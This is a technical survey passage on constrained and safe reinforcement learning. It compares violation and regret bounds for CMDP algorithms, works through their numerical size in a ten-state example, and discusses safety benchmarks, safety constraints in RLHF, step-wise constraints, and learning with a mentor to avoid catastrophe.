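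If no policy has any slack, violations of order $\sqrt K$ can be unavoidable. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent has two actions, one with an expected cost of 0.5 and the other with 0.505, but doesn't know which is which. The only safe policy is to always take the lower-cost action. Always taking the other one gives a total violation of 50 over 10,000 episodes.

The agent cannot tell the two cases apart reliably enough to avoid this. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that the probability of any event during the run differs between the two cases by at most about 0.5. Averaged over both cases, the agent therefore takes the costly action with probability at least 0.25 in every episode. Its expected total violation is at least 12.5 in one of the cases, or $\sqrt K/8$ for general $K$ if the cost difference is $1/(2\sqrt K)$. No episode has a negative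 violation, so the signed and positive totals are equal. Ignoring reward would not help. As in many lower bounds, the hard problem changes with $K$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also derives lower bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on both regret and violation, for constraints that apply to each action. In its construction, every action other than the optimal one incurs a violation of 1, so the agent has no safe but suboptimal action to choose while it learns. This bound does not extend to problems with a strictly safe policy, for which CV-OPS keeps total violation constant.

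When costs have a fixed distribution, OptCMDP already achieves the $\sqrt K$ rate for the positive total without requiring slack. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) presents WC-OPS, an algorithm that also allows rewards, and even costs, to change arbitrarily. With fixed cost distributions, its regret and positive total are both of order $\sqrt K$, and neither bound depends on the slack.

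The best earlier algorithm for both kinds of cost had bounds of order $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ or $K^{3/4}$, whichever was smaller, and bounded only the signed total violation. For a million episodes and a slack below about 0.18, the smaller is $K^{3/4}$, which is 31,623. WC-OPS improves on this because it does not use a Lagrange multiplier, whose size would depend on the slack. Like OptCMDP, it considers every plausibly safe policy. In synthetic experiments with fixed distributions, it lost about as much reward as OptCMDP and had considerably smaller violations.

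### Constraints that change over time

All these results about violations assume that expected costs stay the same. If an opponent can choose the costs anew in every round, even the signed total and the reward regret cannot both be sublinear in general. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved this with a repeated game that has no states to learn about. In each round, the agent decides whether to go or hold back, while the opponent independently makes the round calm or costly:

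| | Calm round | Costly round |
|---|---|---|
| Go | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Hold back | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The agent must keep its long-run average cost at or below zero. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, that would have met this limit. If at most half of the rounds are costly, that policy is to always go, which earns an average reward of 1.

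The opponent keeps making rounds costly until the agent has gone in no more than three quarters of all rounds so far. It then makes the same number of rounds calm and repeats the cycle. If the agent's share never falls to three quarters, the costly rounds continue forever and its average cost stays near 0.5 or higher. If the share does fall that far, the cycle ends with half of all rounds having been costly, so the benchmark is 1. But the agent has gone in at most seven eighths of the rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. If a cycle ends at round 10,000, for example, the agent's total reward is at least 1,250 below the benchmark.

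The benchmark can offset early costs against low-cost rounds that haven't happened yet, while any agent has to limit its costs before it knows whether those rounds will come. A one-state CMDP with changing costs includes this game, so the impossibility applies to CMDPs too, for both the signed and the positive total.

Mannor and colleagues also show that the agent in this game can satisfy the limit and still guarantee a long-run average reward of at least $1-q$, where $q$ is the fraction of costly rounds. If half of the rounds are costly, that is 0.5 instead of 1. In general, they treat the benchmark as a function of the opponent's choices and replace it with the highest convex function that lies on or below it. With a single constraint, the agent cannot attain any higher target.

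Stradi and colleagues lower the target in another way. With changing costs, WC-OPS keeps the signed total at order $\sqrt K$ but compares its reward with only a fraction $\alpha$ of the best reward that any policy could earn without constraints:

$$\alpha = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Here costs are at most 1 and the limit is 0. The slack $\rho$ has a stricter meaning than before: some policy must have a cost of at most $-\rho$ for every action it may take, in every episode. To see where the fraction comes from in a one-step problem, mix this safe policy with any other, giving the other a probability of $\alpha$. The worst possible cost is

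$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}(-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}(1) = 0,$$

so the mixture is safe whatever the opponent does, and with non-negative rewards it earns at least $\alpha$ times the other policy's reward. For $\rho = 0.5$, the agent is guaranteed a third of the unconstrained optimum; for $\rho = 0.1$, about 9 percent. The violation bound still holds when $\rho = 0$, but the reward guarantee is then empty.

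WC-OPS can be run without knowing in advance whether costs will change. It normally estimates each cost with a plain average. If the running total of observed costs by episode $k$ exceeds a limit of order $\sqrt k$, it gives recent observations more weight. When the cost distributions are fixed, the total stays below that limit with high probability, so the algorithm keeps using the plain average.

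*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) weakens the benchmark in another way, by requiring it to meet its budget over limited stretches of the run and not just over the run as a whole. Such a policy can't offset a long period over budget by staying under budget much later, which is how the original benchmark gained its advantage in the game above.

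## What the bounds say at realistic numbers of episodes

The main algorithms differ in what the user must know beforehand and in which violation total they control. For costs with a fixed distribution, and leaving out logarithms, the theorems give these rates:

| Algorithm | Knowledge required | Total bounded | Violation | Reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | that a safe policy exists | positive | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
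| WC-OPS | that a safe policy exists | positive | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptDual-CMDP | an upper bound on the price | signed | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Müller and colleagues' regularised method | the slack | positive | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ |
| CPD-PO | the slack | positive | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of a strictly safe policy | signed | constant | $\sqrt K$ |
| FlexDOME | the slack | positive | constant up to logarithms | $K^{5/6}$ |
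| CV-OPS | that a strictly safe policy exists | positive | constant | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | positive | zero | $\sqrt K$ |
| MA-OPS | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | positive | zero | $\sqrt K$ |

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* proves $\sqrt K$ bounds on both reward regret and the total of positive violations in problems described by $d$ features. Its multiplier update sums only the positive estimated violations, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

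These rates apply to very long runs. Liu and colleagues note that their table of rates holds only once $K$ exceeds some polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, and that it omits terms that do not depend on $K$. The omitted factors can be very large even in a small problem.

### A problem with ten states

The example is a CMDP with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. The cost threshold is 5, and a strictly safe policy has an expected cost of 4, so its slack is 1. The permitted chance of failure is $\delta = 0.05$. Every number for this problem is calculated from the published formulas.

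An episode's cost is at most 10, so no policy can exceed the threshold by more than 5 per episode. The total violation over $K$ episodes is therefore at most $5K$ whatever the agent does, and a theorem is informative only when its bound is below $5K$.

Liu and colleagues restate the OptCMDP bound as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, which here is

$$100\sqrt{5{,}000}\,\sqrt K \approx 7{,}071\sqrt K .$$

This is less than $5K$ when $\sqrt K$ exceeds 1,414, so the bound is uninformative for the first 2 million episodes. The threshold is different for other versions of the bound and other algorithms. All values in this table omit numerical constants and logarithms.

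| Bound | Value in this problem | Episodes before it drops below $5K$ |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, as published | $1{,}000\sqrt K$ | 40,000 |
| OptCMDP, with the missing factor of $A$ | $2{,}236\sqrt K$ | 200,000 |
| OptCMDP, as Liu and colleagues restate it | $7{,}071\sqrt K$ | 2 million |
| Adversarial linear CMDPs, one feature per state-action pair | $37{,}600\sqrt K$ + 1.25 billion | 400 million |
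| CPD-PO | $223{,}607\sqrt K$ | 2 billion |

The first three rows describe the same algorithm, so the fifty-fold difference between them comes entirely from the proofs. The rows omit the terms that do not grow with $K$. For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues give such a term, which is about 66,000 here and raises the second row from 200,000 to about 225,000 episodes. For OptCMDP-bonus, the version with the smaller linear programme, the term is 550 million, and the bound becomes informative only after about 115 million episodes.

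Numerical constants matter more. Liu and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. For their own lowered cost estimates, they bound the sum of the estimation errors by

$$8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{16S^2AH} = 6.25\times 10^{-7},$$

plus a lower-order term. With these factors, the bound drops below $5K$ only after about 4.7 billion episodes. The 8 is a generous rounding. The preceding line of the proof gives about 4.4 for this problem, which would reduce the wait to 1.4 billion.

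A bound below $5K$ is also a weak guarantee, since it only rules out the case where every episode has the largest possible violation. Guaranteeing an average violation below 0.1 per episode takes 5 billion episodes under the simple bound of $7{,}071\sqrt K$ and about 14 trillion under the version with constants.

### When the constant bound takes effect

OptPess-PrimalDual has a ceiling on its signed total that does not depend on $K$. To find its size, start with the safety margin, which in this problem is

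$$\varepsilon_k = 35{,}355\;\frac{L_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,L_k}}, \qquad L_k = \ln(k/\delta') = \ln k + 14.29 .$$

The first phase of the proof lasts until the margin is down to half the slack, which is 0.5. Setting $\varepsilon_k = 0.5$ and squaring gives

$$k = 5\times 10^9\,\Bigl(L_k + 2 + \frac{1}{L_k}\Bigr).$$

Since $k$ also appears inside the logarithm, we solve the equation by repeated substitution, which converges to $k = 2.12\times 10^{11}$, where $L_k$ is 40.4. The first phase therefore lasts about 212 billion episodes, or 6,700 years at one episode per second.

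The theorem's ceiling allows the largest possible violation in each of these episodes:

$$5 \times 2.12\times 10^{11} \approx 1.06\times 10^{12}.$$

Its second term adds about $2\times 10^{10}$, for a total of roughly $1.08\times 10^{12}$. The bound is lower than $5K$ only after about 216 billion episodes, so it is uninformative throughout the phase in which it allows violations. A larger slack shortens this first phase, but even if some policy had no cost at all, which would make the slack 5, the phase would still last 7.8 billion episodes.

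A constant must eventually be smaller than any multiple of $\sqrt K$, but when that happens depends heavily on how one treats the numerical factors:

| Comparison | Episodes before the constant is smaller |
|---|---|
| Constant with all factors, $7{,}071\sqrt K$ without them | about $2\times 10^{16}$ |
| Both with their factors | about $8\times 10^{12}$ |
| Both without their factors | about $2\times 10^{9}$ |

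The first comparison is biased against OptPess-PrimalDual because it includes the numerical constants and logarithms on only one side. The second is the best match and uses the explicit error bound given earlier, but its 8 trillion episodes are still far more than any training run uses.

The near-constant bound for FlexDOME takes even longer to have any effect. In its own experimental setting, with a slack of 1, the unscaled margin of about 42,000 takes more than $10^{30}$ episodes to shrink to 0.5. The proof in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* treats the length of the phase before then as a constant because it does not depend on the total number of episodes.

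### How long OptPess-LP waits

OptPess-LP guarantees zero violation from the first episode, so large constants delay learning without weakening the safety guarantee. The agent runs the known safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below 4.5, the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the threshold.

The true cost is 4, so the uncertainty allowance must fall below 0.5 in total. At each of the ten steps, it is $1 + HS = 101$ times the confidence radius. The best case is a safe policy that takes the same route every time, because after $k$ episodes it has visited each state and action on its route $k$ times. If the average costs and transitions are accurate, the agent can leave the safe policy once

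$$10\times 101\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta')}{k}} < 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k > 4.08\times 10^6\,\ln(K/\delta').$$

The smallest planned run that satisfies this has about 135 million episodes. In any shorter run, the agent would follow the safe policy throughout. If the policy's visits are spread evenly over all ten states at every step, the minimum rises to about 1.4 billion episodes.

Liu and colleagues' upper bound on the length of this phase, $H^4S^3A/\text{slack}^2$, comes to 50 million without its constants and logarithms. That is less than half of the best case, so dropping those factors makes the bound misleading as an estimate.

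The wait is much shorter if the safe policy has more slack. With a known policy that never incurs a cost, it is about 4.8 million episodes at best. It could therefore be worthwhile to search for a safe policy with more slack, as MA-OPS does in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*.

### Why actual violations can be much smaller

All these bounds are worst-case guarantees that cover every CMDP of the given size and slack, including those designed to make learning difficult. An agent may therefore accumulate less violation than a bound of $10^{12}$ allows.

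Much of the gap comes from large confidence allowances. Suppose the agent in the ten-state problem has tried an action 10,000 times at the same state and step, in a run planned for 2 million episodes. The average of the observed costs, each between 0 and 1, has a standard error of at most 0.005. Errors in the estimated transitions typically change the estimate of the remaining cost by less than 0.05. The allowance in Liu and colleagues' formula is 5.4, roughly a hundred times larger. It has to cover unlucky samples for every state, action and step, and it is calculated as if the errors for all the possible next states push the estimate in the same direction.

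A practitioner would also choose very different settings for OptPess-PrimalDual. After a million episodes, its safety margin is still 194, although no policy can have a cost above 10. By then the margins have raised the Lagrange multiplier on cost to about 37,000, while its optimal value in this problem is at most 10, the largest possible reward difference divided by the slack. The agent therefore gives reward almost no weight and runs whichever policy has the lowest estimated cost. Some of those policies may violate the constraint, since the estimates favour unfamiliar actions, but the agent seems unlikely to incur the maximum violation for 212 billion episodes. With the published settings, a very long period of poor reward is the likelier problem.

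Reducing the margin to a sensible size, as in the FlexDOME experiments, may give much better behaviour, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### A flat curve and a guarantee

Experiments usually show total violation as a curve averaged over several runs. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) plots regret and violation over 32,000 steps, averaged over ten trials, with 95 percent confidence bands. It also proves a violation bound of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run that never restarts.

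Over the last tenth of a 32,000-step run, a total violation proportional to $\sqrt T$ grows by only about 5 percent, and one proportional to $\ln T$ by about 1 percent. Both may look as flat as a constant total, especially inside a confidence band. Doubling the length of the run makes the three easier to tell apart, because the square root then grows by 41 percent and the logarithm by about 7 percent.

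An average over runs also doesn't show how often individual runs exceed a bound. A theorem with $\delta = 0.05$ limits the probability of exceeding its bound to 5 percent, whereas a confidence band around a mean describes uncertainty about that mean. If ten independent runs all stay within some limit, the chance that another run exceeds it could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a chance above 5 percent with the same confidence takes 59 independent runs that all stay within the limit. Even then, the evidence covers only one environment and one set of algorithm settings.

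Experiments give a realistic estimate of how much violation to expect, which these theorems do not. A user choosing between two algorithms for a simulator they can run many times will learn more from the measured total violation than from bounds that exceed $5K$.

### Counting violations in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies and estimates, often for robots with continuous positions and movements. Problems with continuous positions have infinitely many states, so the formulas in $S$ and $A$ give no usable number for them.

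*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with 18 benchmark environments. Before that, some researchers compared learning curves by eye, looking for fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues proposed three measures: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training, which they called the cost rate. They insisted that the cost rate include all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test episodes.

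The cost rate reflects the costs incurred during learning, unlike the final policy's cost. But it lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, as the signed total does. Calculating the positive total requires the cost of each successive policy, which in practice has to be estimated from several episodes.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) counts catastrophic failures, such as a walking robot falling over. The agent trains a second network, the safety critic, to overestimate the probability of failure. Before each move, the agent draws actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one is low enough. If 100 attempts produce no such action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

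Under one of the paper's theorems, total failures over $T$ samples are of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem requires the permitted failure probability to shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. Much of the rate comes from this requirement, since an agent that always fails with probability $1/\sqrt t$ has about $2\sqrt T$ expected failures in total. The paper concludes that training converges to a policy without failures, but a bound of this kind still allows the number of failures to grow without limit. In continuous environments like those in the experiments, $|\mathcal S|$ is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound.

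The main experiments also fix the limit at 0.03 instead of shrinking it, which allows an average of 30 failures per 1,000 episodes for as long as training continues. Across the simulated tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. This is useful evidence that a cautious critic helps, although it comes from only four random seeds. With the limit set to zero, the agent still failed quite often at first, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the untrained critic. They also note that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about danger only from a failure signal.

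An agent can avoid some of those early failures by starting with safe behaviour, as OptPess-LP does. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to continuous problems. Its agent starts with a set of policies the user knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. It first runs the safe policies that visit the situations where it is most uncertain, so that it can certify more policies as safe, and later maximises reward.

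The theory guarantees safety with high probability when the unknown dynamics are smooth enough to model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues use a practical variant with neural networks and report significantly fewer violations on Safety Gym. The guarantee would cover this variant only if the networks' uncertainty estimates were also reliable, so these results are empirical.

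Oscillation around the limit remains common. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested on the Bullet Safety Gym tasks struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the constraint boundary.

IP3O, the method proposed in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had the lowest violations overall on these tasks and on a set of speed-limited walking tasks. The paper puts it slightly above the best competitor on the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

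*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, usually with ten random seeds. The benchmark runs on graphics processors, and training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Each run lasted 500 million steps, which would make 50 million ten-step episodes. That is too few for OptPess-LP to leave its safe policy in the ten-state problem.

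Their main results concern the final policy, which they call safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. By this standard, no method dominated across the tasks. They report cumulative violations during training separately, and the two measures can give different results. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must respect a speed limit, most methods exceeded the cost limit during training but ended with a safe policy. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the agent violates the constraint, had the highest cumulative violation on nearly every task. For a policy trained entirely in simulation, the final cost may be all that matters, but a robot that learns in the real world also incurs every violation during training.

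## What violation totals leave out about harm

Whether a violation total measures harm depends on whether the harm comes only from cost above the threshold, from every unit of cost, or from a single irreversible event.

### Harm from cost above the threshold

Suppose a river can dilute a factory's waste up to some daily amount, and only the excess kills fish. A clean day does not bring the fish back, and the positive total reflects this by not letting clean days offset earlier excess. But it is calculated from the expected cost of each day's policy, while the fish deaths depend on the waste the factory actually releases.

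In the two-action example, the best safe policy has a cost of 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold, in half of its episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, this excess adds up to about 2,500, but the positive total is zero. An agent that always acts has an excess of about 4,000 and a positive total of 3,000. Switching from always acting to the best safe policy therefore removes all of the violation but only 37.5 percent of the harm measured by the excess.

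An episode's expected excess is always at least as large as its policy's violation, because runs under the limit offset runs over it when each policy's violation is calculated, before the violations are summed across episodes.

A longer episode can accumulate more cost, even under a policy that satisfies the constraint. Suppose episodes have ten steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, and the threshold on expected cost per episode is $\tau = 0.5$. A policy that has no cost in 95 percent of episodes and the maximum cost of 10 in the other 5 percent meets this threshold exactly. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $\tau/x$ of a safe policy's episodes can reach a cost of $x$. For $x = 10$ that is 5 percent, so this policy has as many of the worst possible episodes as the constraint allows.

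### Harm from every unit of cost

If each unit of cost does the same harm, total harm is proportional to total cost, which in expectation equals $\tau K$ plus the signed total. An agent with zero violation in every episode can still incur an expected total cost of $\tau K$, which grows linearly in $K$. The table uses the earlier calculations to give the total cost in the two-action example for OptCMDP and for the pessimistic agent that never violates the constraint.

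| Agent | Total cost after 10,000 episodes | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| OptCMDP | 5,846 | 509,960 |
| Pessimistic agent | about 4,200 | about 490,000 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |

After a million episodes, OptCMDP has a total violation of nearly 10,000 and the pessimistic agent has none, but their total costs differ by only about 4 percent. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the best safe policy's total cost by 100,000, about ten times OptCMDP's total violation. For this kind of harm, the choice of threshold matters more over a long run than the choice between these two algorithms.

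Offsetting does no damage here, so the signed total describes the harm better than the positive total does.

When the budget is for money or energy, the designer usually wants to allow offsetting. Suppose acting earns 2 on busy days and 1 on quiet days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the agent knows which kind it is facing. If each day has its own limit of 0.5, the agent acts with probability 0.625 every day and earns 0.94 per day on average. If the limit applies only to the long-run average, the agent can always act on busy days and act with probability 0.25 on quiet ones, which earns 1.125 per day on average, 20 percent more, for the same total cost.

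Even for energy, when the agent uses it can matter. An agent that always acts for 625 episodes and then waits for 375 ends with a signed total of zero. This works if a yearly allowance of 500 units is available from the start. But a battery that gains 0.5 units per episode would be 187.5 units short by episode 625, unless it began with a reserve of that size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* mentions a separate line of work on "knapsack" constraints, in which learning stops once the budget runs out.

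Wear is a less clear case. A machine that runs at loads of 0.7 and 0.3 on alternate days has the same average load as one that always runs at 0.5. The two wear equally fast if wear is proportional to load, but the alternating machine wears 48 percent faster if wear grows with the cube of the load. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* includes mechanical and thermal stress in power grids and overshooting a limit in automated anaesthesia among the harms that cannot be averaged out.

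### Offsetting between answers in language models

The same problem arises when developers train language models to be both helpful and harmless. In some methods, one model scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for harmfulness, with harmfulness scores above zero counting as unsafe. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harmfulness score over all prompts at or below zero.

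Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the flaw in averaging costs over prompts "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second answer is unsafe. A total that counts only positive violations over training would not reveal this either, because it averages over prompts before taking the positive part.

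The scale of the scores makes the offsetting worse. The cost model converts a score $C$ into a probability $e^C/(1+e^C)$ that people would label the response unsafe. This probability is about 99 percent for a score of 5 and 0.005 percent for −10. Lowering the safe answer's score from −10 to −20 would make almost no practical difference, but it would offset two more answers with a score of 5.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, takes the positive part of each response's cost before averaging, so the two answers in the example get an average penalty of 2.5. In each batch, RePO trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost rises after every unsafe response, up to a cap, and never falls. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would be less justified here, because the average of the positive parts cannot go below zero, so no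 policy can satisfy the constraint with slack.

They compared RePO with SafeRLHF, which limits the average cost, on two small open models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
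| | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results are more telling. The average costs after the two kinds of training are close, but RePO cuts the share of unsafe responses from 9.4 to 3.9 percent. The cost model that judged these responses also supplied the training signal, which may make both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly separate set of prompts and also rated RePO better, but it still rated 28 percent of the responses unsafe.

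In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite view and penalises the average cost only when it exceeds the threshold, so the −10 and 5 in the example would incur no penalty. The paper argues that a limit on every sample would have to hold for the worst possible response, which makes the optimisation brittle. Peng and colleagues agree that a model with no unsafe responses is extremely hard to find. But RePO averages the harm over sampled responses, without letting the safe ones cancel it, rather than searching for the worst response. The objection therefore applies more to RePO's stated goal than to its training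 method.

### Limits that apply at every step

Some formulations of safe reinforcement learning remove the averaging within an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ and call the state unsafe if this exceeds a limit $\tau$. Their total covers the states that the agent actually visits:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\{0,\ c(s_h^k)-\tau\},$$

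where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. A policy satisfies the constraint only if its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is zero. This makes it an almost-sure constraint. If acting in the two-action example led to an unsafe state, the agent could only ever wait, even if the chance were one in a million instead of 80 percent.

Unlike the earlier almost-sure limit of 5 units of damage per episode, a step-wise limit gives the agent no budget to spend.

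Avoiding unsafe states requires looking ahead. A car heading for a wall may be in a safe state now but moving too fast to stop in time. Xiong and colleagues therefore call a state "potentially unsafe" if every available action has some chance of leading to a state that is unsafe or potentially unsafe. Someone who knew all the possible transitions could find these states by working backwards from the last step.

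The SUCBVI algorithm has to discover the transitions. It first treats every state and action as safe. It marks a state as unsafe once even a lowered estimate of its cost exceeds the limit, and it records each transition it observes. Before each episode, it works backwards through these records and, where possible, plans only with actions that have no known route to an unsafe state.

Over $T = KH$ total steps, the violation is at most of order $\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that the $\sqrt{ST}$ term is unavoidable in the worst case. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $g$, the bound improves to $S/g + S^2AH^2$, which grows with $T$ only through the logarithmic factors.

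The $S/g$ term reflects how long the agent takes to recognise an unsafe state. With ten states, a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the published confidence interval guarantees that the agent will recognise a state whose cost is 0.5 above the limit after about 610 visits. If the cost is only 0.01 above the limit, this may take 1.5 million visits. The slightly unsafe state can therefore contribute more total violation than the very unsafe one, about 15,300 compared with 306.

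The other term matters more for severe accidents because SUCBVI cannot learn that an action can lead to danger until it happens. There are up to $S^2AH$ possible transitions, and the first occurrence of each may cause violations throughout an episode of $H$ steps, so the term is $S^2AH^2$. In the ten-state problem from the previous section, it equals 50,000.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* applies the limit to each action in each state. It assumes that every state has a safe action, so the agent never has to look ahead to avoid reaching a state without one. Earlier methods for this setting could keep the agent safe throughout, but they had to be given in advance either a safe action for every state or a map of safe transitions.

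The paper's own algorithm, LSVI-AE, does not need this knowledge. It lowers an action's score in proportion to the action's estimated violation, with a weight of at least $k$ in episode $k$, so the penalty is mild at first and severe later. When rewards, transitions and costs are linear in $d$ features, total violation is of order $H\sqrt{dK}$ and reward regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithms. The paper defends early risk-taking because it makes most later episodes safer, but this is worthwhile only if the agent survives the early episodes.

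### Harm that ends the run

In an episodic CMDP, a crash in episode 3 does not prevent episode 4. When a catastrophe would end the process, what matters is the chance that it ever happens. If the chance in round $k$ is $p_k$, given that none has happened before, the overall chance is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k).$$

| Chance in round $k$ | Overall chance after 10,000 rounds | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|
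| $0.01/\sqrt k$ | 86% | almost 100% |
| $0.01/k$ | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| $0.01/k^{3/2}$ | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The average chance of a catastrophe per round tends to zero in all three rows, but in the first row the agent almost certainly causes one. For the overall chance to be small, the sum of the $p_k$ must be small, not just finite, since a sum of 3 means an overall chance of at least 95 percent. The overall chance also leaves out part of the loss, because a catastrophe in round 100 destroys the reward from every later round.

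One could try to express this in a CMDP by giving a catastrophe a cost of 1 and choosing a tiny threshold. The threshold must be one in a million to keep the expected number of catastrophes over 10,000 episodes at 0.01. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy's slack can exceed one in a million. OptPess-LP's regret bound contains a factor of $1/\text{slack}$, which is therefore at least a million. The bound on how long it runs only the known safe policy contains $1/\text{slack}^2$, which is at least a trillion. The guarantee may also fail in up to a fraction $\delta$ of runs, and the usual $\delta$ of 5 percent is larger than the risk the guarantee was meant to control.

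### Asking for help

An agent that learns about danger only by trying things cannot solve this problem, since an untried action may be excellent or disastrous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an automated one. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the risk of an action. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ rounds minus its own.

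They require this total regret, not just its average, to tend to zero as $T$ grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help. Risk still accumulates within a run, but an agent set up for a longer run must end it with less added risk in total. The agent may still be unsafe if the mentor is.

The agent also needs a way to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

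Without further restrictions, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds provably has a worst-case regret that tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section does not help in any other. With $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, no single mistake has a risk above one in 20,000. But if the agent has to guess in nearly all the sections, its chance of surviving a million rounds is only about four in a million.

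The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs its policies can label in every possible way, and the inputs must not be too concentrated. If the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, the result holds even when an opponent chooses the inputs.

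The algorithm keeps weights on the candidate policies. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and updates the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. If inputs have $n$ features, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, updating the weights limits the number of mistakes to $T^{1/(2n+1)}$, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk of each mistake to $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. The limit on the number of mistakes grows with $T$, but the product of the two limits, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, shrinks.

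A follow-up paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, changes the balance and asks less often. For a million rounds, the rates without constants and logarithms are:

| | Regret, one feature | Requests, one feature | Regret, ten features | Requests, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 algorithm | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
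| 2025 algorithm | 0.03 | 32,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The ten-feature figures are poor, and the omitted logarithm makes them worse. In the 2024 bound, the factor $T^{-1/21}\ln T$ rises until $T$ reaches about 1.3 billion and falls below 1 only after more than $10^{41}$ rounds. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until then unless the other constants are very small.

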